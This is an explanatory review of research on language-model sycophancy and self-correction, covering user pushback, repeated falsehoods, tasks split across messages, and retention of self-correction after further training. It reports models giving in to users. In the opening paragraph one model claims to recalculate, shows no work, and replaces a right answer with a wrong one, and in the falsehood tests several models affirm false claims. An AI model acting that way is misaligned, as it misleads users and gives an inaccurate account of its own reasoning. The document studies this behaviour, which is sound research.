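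A model may change its answer because it has rechecked its work or because it has given in to the user. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) showed this with a task that required models to track two counters through a series of updates. When the user voiced a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Under most kinds of polite pressure, it wrote out new calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, and about nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. In one reply, it said it was recalculating but showed no working and replaced its right answer with a wrong one.

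## Whether corrections last in longer conversations and after further training

Ma and colleagues' tests of user pressure ended after two exchanges, but real conversations can go on much longer. Models become less reliable as a conversation develops, partly because their own early answers stay in it, though training can prevent much of this decline. There is much less evidence on what happens when a developer trains a model again after teaching it to correct itself.

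### The same false claim fifty times

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested what happens when a user keeps repeating a false statement. They repeated each of 100 statements, from "A square has five sides" to claims about obscure subjects, 50 times in the same conversation with each of seven models. The user offered no evidence, so the right response was to reject the claim every time.

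ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that all seven models sometimes agreed with false statements that were repeated to them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed a false statement on about 4 of 5,000 turns (0.08%), and GPT-3.5 did so on about 615 (12.3%). GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first but affirmed 18 by the 50th repetition.

Some models switched back and forth between rejecting and accepting the same statement, a pattern the researchers call reverberation. A model that returned to the right answer could therefore switch back to a wrong one a few messages later. According to *Study*, a University of Arizona news release about the results, all seven models were easier to mislead on obscure topics.

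In another experiment, the user argued more and more forcefully. DeepSeek-R1 gave in most often, on 22.2% of turns. That figure is uncertain because its replies were often sarcastic and the labellers disagreed about what they meant.

The researchers also retested the models on the statements they had wrongly affirmed. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors. According to ScholarPeer, however, the retest took place in a new conversation, and some models had few errors to correct. The result suggests that the models retained the correct information, much as GPT-4 identified most of its false justifications in a new session. It doesn't show that they would have corrected themselves in the original conversation.

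### One task spread over several messages

A conversation can also go wrong when the user says nothing false. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. The simulated user mentions the melting last. A model that answers just before that message will get 3 hours. The melting reduces Jay's progress to 12 snowballs an hour, so the answer becomes 5 hours and the model has to discard its earlier one.

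The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including school mathematics, Python programs and database queries. They ran each task ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Splitting a task across several messages lowered performance by 39% on average, compared with giving it in one message. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% in mathematics and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

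To separate ability from luck, Laban and colleagues looked at the spread of the ten scores on each task. If $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of those scores, then

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}, \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

Splitting the task lowered aptitude by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability. The models could often still solve a task on a good run, but their bad runs became much worse. Even when GPT-4o and the simulated user both always chose the most likely token, GPT-4o's unreliability was about 30 points, compared with 3 when it received the whole task at once. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

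The number of messages seems to matter less than whether new information changes an earlier answer. On 31 of the more complicated tasks, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one message to 49 with just two. But translating a document a few sentences at a time caused no drop in performance, probably because each new sentence leaves the earlier translations unchanged.

### How often models recover

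The results are less absolute than the claim in the paper's summary that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover". In one experiment, the simulated user restated the whole task at the end of the conversation and also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, conference version). In another experiment, every message repeated all the pieces of the task revealed so far. The table gives average accuracy on four kinds of task.

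| How the model received the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| List of pieces, one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per message, repeating earlier pieces | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per message, everything restated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

A conversation counts as a success if any of the model's answers is right. By that measure, GPT-4o had failed in about 41 of every 100 split conversations before the final message restated the list, and it then answered correctly in about 17 of those 41. Given the same list in a new conversation, GPT-4o fails only 9 times in 100. If the earlier messages had done no harm, it should have recovered in at least 32 of the 41, so it recovered little more than half as often as expected.

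Laban and colleagues attribute the failures to models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions and then relying too much on those first attempts. Warning a model that the user might gradually reveal the task raised performance by only about 1%. The researchers advise users to ask the model to combine all their requirements into one instruction, then use it to start a new conversation.

### Newer models and edited conversations

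Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onwards. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average accuracy loss fell from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with five models. Splitting the task lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Some of the apparent large improvement since the 2025 study must come from differences in the setup, because GPT-4o was in both studies and lost about 28 points in the earlier one. Within the newer study, Luna lost about 6 points less than GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 scored highest when it received the whole task at once but didn't have the smallest loss, so a more capable model isn't necessarily steadier in conversation.

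To test whether the models' own replies were causing the problem, Li and colleagues replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations but made 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail. The average score across all tasks rose by only 2.7 points. It rose by 22 points on tasks that require commands to other software but fell by 13 points on programming, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program contain useful work.

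The researchers then took conversations in which the model had failed a task split across several messages, though it could solve the same task given in one message. They replaced one reply at a time and had the model rewrite everything after it. This led to a correct final answer at least once in 76 of 157 conversations (48.4%). That figure overstates the harm from individual replies, because each conversation got about six tries and some reruns would have succeeded by luck. For Qwen3-14B, the researchers also reran conversations without changing the reply. Of 219 replacements, 57 did better than the unedited rerun, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference.

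The damaging reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on whether replacing it helped, so a program couldn't simply delete the latest few replies. It would need to find the reply that contains the faulty assumption and keep the useful ones. A model needs the same selectivity when it revises a chain of thought.

### Training a model to wait for the facts

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, reduced the loss by training models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on split mathematics problems. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach each model to hold back its answer and ask for missing facts. They then used the model as its own teacher. One copy saw the whole problem in a single message, while the copy in training saw it piece by piece, with its own earlier replies in between. The training brought the second copy's probabilities for each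 token of the final answer closer to the first copy's:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{JS}\big(p_t^{\text{single}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{split}}\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $D_{JS}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, with zero meaning they are identical. The table gives accuracy on 103 new school mathematics problems, which each model attempted ten times. The single message listed the same pieces.

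| Model | Split, before training | Split, after | Single message, before | Single message, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.2% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9% | 78.7% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82.2% | 77.8% |
| Phi-4 14B | 61.2% | 82.4% | 89.4% | 88.0% |

The training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap, but it lowered the smallest model's accuracy on single messages by 7.6 points. Instructions alone were unreliable. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to wait until it had every number lowered its accuracy on split problems from 44.7% to 31.3%, though the same instruction helped Phi-4.

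As with SCoRe, the model improved more when it practised on its own current output. Llama 3.1 8B reached 55.6% after the fine-tuning stage alone. Adding the self-teaching stage raised this to 60.0% when the earlier replies came from a fixed collection, and to 71.7% when the model wrote them itself during training.

The gain may come more from avoiding early mistakes than from correcting them. In an example from Llama 3.1 8B, the original model makes up missing values and uses them to reach a wrong answer. The trained model asks for the values, so it has no wrong answer to correct.

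Chen and colleagues ran a small test with corrections. The user first gave a false value, such as $250 for a pair of shoes, and later corrected it to $320. The trained Llama 3.1 8B got 69.5% of these conversations right, compared with 71.0% when the user gave only true values. This is encouraging, but the test covered only 20 problems, and without a score for the untrained model, we can't tell how much the training helped.

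### What further training changes

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't teach the model anything lasting. Text that the model wrote under steering may still influence later replies in the same conversation, but a new conversation starts with the original model.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects carry over to every later conversation. The same weights serve many other purposes, however, and further training adjusts them to suit the new examples. Let $L_A$ be the model's loss on self-correction and $L_B$ its loss on a new subject. One small training step on the new subject, of size $\eta$, changes the self-correction loss by about

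$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

Let $L_A$ be the loss on self-correction and $L_B$ the loss on a new subject. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Learning the new subject improves self-correction if the two gradients point in similar directions, and makes it worse if they point in opposing directions. Take a model with only two weights, where $\nabla L_A$ = (1, 0), $\nabla L_B$ = (−0.6, 0.8) and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1. A training step on the new subject alone lowers $L_B$ by about 0.1 but raises $L_A$ by about 0.06. A step on the sum of both losses lowers each by about 0.04. Mixing self-correction examples with the new ones therefore slows the new learning but protects the old skill.

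Saving the LoRA matrices doesn't make the skill permanent either, because they work together with the original weights. If later training changes those weights, the model may behave differently even with the same matrices.

### Forgetting after self-play

In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) encountered forgetting while training Llama 3.1 8B. In their game, the model solves a mathematics problem and then receives criticism from another copy of itself. The critic tries to point out the mistake if the solution is wrong and invents one if it is right. The solver must decide whether to revise its solution without knowing whether the critic is trying to help or mislead it. In one round, the solver counted 24 ways to arrange the letters of THAT, then corrected its answer to 12 after the critic pointed out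 that T appears twice.

The researchers also wanted the model to check its work without a critic. They prepared 10,000 examples, half that kept a right answer and half that corrected a wrong one. When they trained the model on the game and then on these examples, they saw catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill during later training. They avoided it by training the original model on both sets of data together.

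After the mixed training, asking the model to recheck its answers raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.7 points. For a model trained only on the self-correction examples, rechecking lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The game worked best with both kinds of critic. With only critics that invented mistakes, rechecking lowered accuracy on harder problems by 3.0 points, perhaps because the solver had learned to ignore criticism.

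Wang and colleagues don't give figures for the forgetting or say which skill got worse. The self-correction examples came last, so the model may have forgotten what it learned from the game. The result is a good reason to mix the data, but it doesn't show that later training erases self-correction.

Other evidence is more hopeful, though indirect. Jamei's trained models still scored higher than the original model after further fine-tuning had given them new false beliefs. After training on the split mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues also trained their models on 45 to 201 examples from another kind of task, which taught only the final answers. The models still did well when given the new tasks in pieces. On tasks that require commands to other software, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.9%, up from 45.0% before any training. The models apparently kept the habit of waiting for the facts. But this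 extra training was very short and used the same kind of conversation, so it was a mild test.

### Testing a correction after unrelated training

A stronger test would teach a model to correct itself, train it on something unrelated, such as a new programming language, and then test its self-correction again. An untrained copy would need the same later training, because that training could itself change how often a model corrects mistakes. If $C$ is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects, the share of the original gain that survives is

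$$\text{retention} = \frac{C_{\text{trained, later}} - C_{\text{untrained, later}}}{C_{\text{trained, first}} - C_{\text{untrained, first}}}$$

Suppose the trained model at first corrects 30% of its wrong answers and the untrained model corrects 10%. After both learn the programming language, they correct 22% and 12%. The gain has shrunk from 20 points to 10, so retention is 50%. Looking only at the trained model's fall from 30% to 22% would make the loss seem smaller.

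The researchers would have to collect new errors at each stage because, as SCoRe's developers found, the errors a model makes change as it is trained. They would also need to count how often each model abandons a right answer.

The results would be more useful to developers if researchers also mixed different amounts of self-correction data into the later training, to find the smallest amount that preserves the skill. It would also help to retrain a model that has lost the skill. If a few dozen examples restore it, the later training probably suppressed the skill without erasing it, and a short round of retraining would be enough to repair it. Researchers should also test each version in long conversations, since a model might still correct itself when asked once but stop doing so by the 50th message.
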